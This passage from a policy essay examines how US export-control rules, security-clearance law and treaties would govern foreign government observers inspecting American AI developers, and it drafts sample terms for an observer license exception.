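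The approved bodies in the UAE also remain subject to part 744 of the EAR, which covers dangerous uses and users and includes the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June. An observer exception copied from the UAE rule would therefore leave Commerce free to send another letter on the same ground. Even if BIS closed that gap, it could still suspend any license exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests.

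### Military technical data

The State Department has a broader power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions*, a deputy assistant secretary may make an exception to the ITAR to relieve "exceptional or undue hardship" or when doing so would serve US government interests. An observer would have to rely on the second ground, because missing a weapons test would hardly count as undue hardship.

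The exception is worded broadly enough to override the policy of denying licenses for China, because that policy is part of the ITAR. In practice, an official at that level would be unlikely to show a Chinese observer military data without approval from much higher up. The exception also can't override a statute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), transactions prohibited by United Nations Security Council sanctions are also prohibited under the ITAR, normally for as long as the sanctions last.

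It would usually be easier to keep military data out of the observer's work. For the tests most likely to produce such data, the developer could show her only the scores.

### What a President can do alone

The president can create most of these export waivers without a new law. Congress has given the executive branch wide discretion over exports, and the president can tell Commerce and the State Department how to use it. For example, the UAE rule turned an agreement with another government into an export permission without a vote in Congress.

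The President's power over classified information has a different basis. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a nuclear submarine base in Washington State. He lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions and his past drinking problems. Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the right procedure, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance.

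The Court said that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". In a later brief, the Justice Department relied on this passage to argue that the President decides who is trustworthy and who needs to know a particular secret.

Others read the case more narrowly. In a study summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2009), Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress examined how more than 180 judicial decisions had dealt with *Egan*. He concluded that people often misunderstand the case, since it began as a narrow dispute about a statute. The Court also wrote that judges are reluctant to interfere in these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

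The reasoning in *Egan* supports a presidential power to grant access to a foreign official, although the case was about refusing access to an American employee and does not directly decide the question. If the President can decide who may see a secret, he can presumably let a British evaluator see it, and American officials already share secrets with foreign liaison officers. He would also have to change or waive the executive order that reserves ordinary access for US citizens, and ensure that the industrial security rules allowed the visit.

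The same reasoning makes the president's promise of access weak, because the next president could withdraw it on his first day. The Court said that no one has a "right" to a security clearance, and a foreign official would have even less ground for complaint.

### Where Congress must act

The qualification in *Egan* applies most clearly to Restricted Data, because Congress provided otherwise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act. A president can't use an executive order to show nuclear weapon designs to a foreign observer at an AI developer. That would require an agreement that meets the act's conditions, or Congress would have to change the act.

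The nationality ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories is also statutory, and the Energy Secretary can't waive it for visitors who would see classified information. A president who wanted a permanent team of Chinese observers on a classified AI project at Los Alamos would have to ask Congress for a new law or fit the project into one of the ban's exemptions.

Congress would also have to act to give observers a right of entry. Under all the other waivers, a company could still turn them away. The 2006 act on nuclear inspections lets officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses entry, and another government could not count on access to an AI developer without a similar law.

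The White House can secure some access for foreign observers through voluntary agreements with AI companies. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A later agreement could add foreign auditors. But companies can usually leave a voluntary arrangement, and a rival state would have no way to hold them to it.

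A treaty could set out what observers may see, how they may report and what protects them from arrest. Congress would then pass an act that imposes duties on companies and gives courts a role, and BIS would write the matching export exception. This process can take years. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, and Congress passed the implementing act eight years later. The process can also move quickly if both governments want it enough. Soviet monitors reached Utah the summer after their government signed the INF Treaty.

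Even this would not be permanent, because a president can withdraw from a treaty under its own terms, and American courts will apply a later statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty. A statute is probably firmest for unclassified technology, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. If Congress tried to guarantee a foreign observer's access to classified work, a president could still cite *Egan* and claim the power to end that access.

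### What an observer exception might contain

Suppose Washington wanted to admit the Indian inspector from Vienna and the Chinese official from Beijing, and BIS had to draft an exception for them. It could borrow from existing rules and use terms like these, with the exact periods open to negotiation:

- BIS lists each eligible body by name. The body's own employees qualify whatever their nationality, but its contractors do not, and neither does anyone who works for a military or intelligence service.
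- The exception covers controlled technology and source code relating to the models and computers that the company has agreed to show. It excludes military data, classified information and detailed instructions for making weapons.
- Observers read files on the company's computers and may not copy code, weights or designs.
- The company logs what each observer opens and whom she interviews, keeps the log for five years and gives her a copy.
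- Observers may send agreed measurements and conclusions home without review. US officials have ten days to check any technical passage, and must mark the place if they remove one.
- Commerce can remove a person at once for copying files, breaking the reporting limits or hiding ties to an intelligence service, and her organization may then send a replacement. To suspend the whole organization, Commerce must give 30 days' notice and written reasons.

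The reporting rule would probably be the hardest to draft. Under the UAE rule, the final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. That works for a shipment of cameras to a ministry, but the Indian inspector's organization exists to inform its member states. If each of 40 members counted as an end user of her report, the exception would not apply if even one were unlisted. The exception therefore has to explicitly permit her report to be shared with member states and control what goes into it.

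Marking the deletions would avoid the problem at cleared sites, where a foreign visitor may not learn what officials have withheld. If the Chinese official's report to Beijing had three marked gaps in the section on training runs, his government would at least know where its information was incomplete, rather than having to suspect unmarked deletions on every page.

A copy of the log would help the company show that an observer had opened a file outside the agreed scope, and would help the observer answer a false accusation. The log should record file names and times but not controlled contents, because handing those over could be a further export.

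The ban on copying cannot stop an observer from remembering a training method. The United States accepts that risk with chemical weapons inspectors, whose exception allows them to use abroad what they learned in the country. If the observer were an official from a competing AI power, Washington would probably insist on excluding the most valuable methods from the agreed scope. The observer could still check computing power, test results and which model the company was using, but might miss an advance that came from a better algorithm.

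The 30-day notice period would conflict with BIS's general power to suspend any exception at once. BIS could amend its rules to exempt observers from that power, but a later Commerce Secretary could reverse the amendment. Only Congress could make the notice period binding on the department.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about access

Proposals for international AI agreements already include substantial work for inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the 2024 study discussed above, includes visits to companies and interviews with key employees. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine how far each could check the other's commitments. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which is useful because each government will distrust a plan drafted by the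 other.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If American auditors already checked such limits, a treaty could admit foreign observers to those audits rather than create a separate inspection system.

A treaty right to inspect does not by itself authorize exports. Suppose a treaty lets a Chinese official interview any engineer, and one explains a controlled chip design in reply to a question. Unless the treaty's implementing act or an EAR exception covers that answer, the company may have broken the law by cooperating. Its lawyers will expect this and tell the engineers to say little. An AI agreement would therefore need a provision on deemed exports, like the one the EAR have for chemical weapons inspectors. It would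 also have to address visas, military data and reports that leave the country.

### Would a rival believe the promise?

A waiver that Commerce can cancel by letter offers a rival government little reassurance. The Chinese government would most want an observer in the building when an American developer had made a sudden advance, which is also when Washington would have the strongest reason to remove the observer. Months of access to ordinary work would not make up for losing access at that point.

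Recent events make waivers look even less dependable. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a July comment from the British think tank Chatham House, called Washington's approach to controlling powerful AI volatile and argued that it undercuts global safety and governance. Export controls have also become a way to press companies to cooperate. According to Stan, a White House official had named them as a possible means of pressure before the Pentagon's Emil Michael defended that use in October. A foreign observer could lose access because of a dispute between the government and the company she was observing, regardless of her own conduct.

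Revocable access is still useful to Beijing, because an expulsion is evidence that a developer may be hiding something. That evidence is weaker the more often Washington expels observers for unrelated reasons. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer is hiding a dangerous breakthrough, and an 80% chance that Washington would expel the observer in that case. If the chance of expulsion were only 2% when the developer was hiding nothing, an expulsion should raise Beijing's estimate from 5% to about 68%. If that chance were 30%, the estimate should rise only to about 12%.

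Limits on removal therefore help even if they can't guarantee access. If Commerce must give reasons and choose from a short list of grounds, an expulsion without a good reason becomes a clear warning to Beijing. Washington would know this and would hesitate to send that warning over a minor dispute. But Beijing might react drastically to an expulsion that had an innocent explanation, so the two governments would need a way to talk before the observer left.

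### The case for keeping the power to revoke

American security officials could reply that they would admit a rival's observer only if they could remove him. They might later discover that he works for an intelligence service, or a model might gain an ability that nobody expected when the parties agreed on what he could see. AI changes so quickly that an access list could be out of date within months, while a treaty might take years to amend. Congress is also more likely to accept observers if it knows the government can stop a visit that goes wrong.

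This argument is convincing as a case for removing individual observers. No state should have to keep a suspected spy in a laboratory during a dispute over notice, and the Soviet monitors in Utah had to leave immediately if they broke the rules. But removing one monitor did not end the inspections, because Moscow could send another. The argument is much less convincing as a case for a power to end all observation by letter, since one person's misconduct is no reason to reject every replacement.

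The problem is harder to solve when the danger comes from the information itself. If a developer finds a cheap way to train a far more capable model, replacing one Chinese official with another does nothing to protect the method. Washington would want to exclude both officials just when Beijing most wanted to know what had happened, and careful drafting can't remove that conflict.

Governments could give the firmest guarantees for the least revealing kinds of access. The United States could promise six months' notice before it stopped a rival from counting chips, reading power meters and watching agreed tests, because an observer learns little from these that would help build a model. It could let observers read code and training records under a license exception that it was free to suspend. If it suspended the exception, the rival would lose the closer view but could still check whether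 the developer's use of computing power had suddenly increased.
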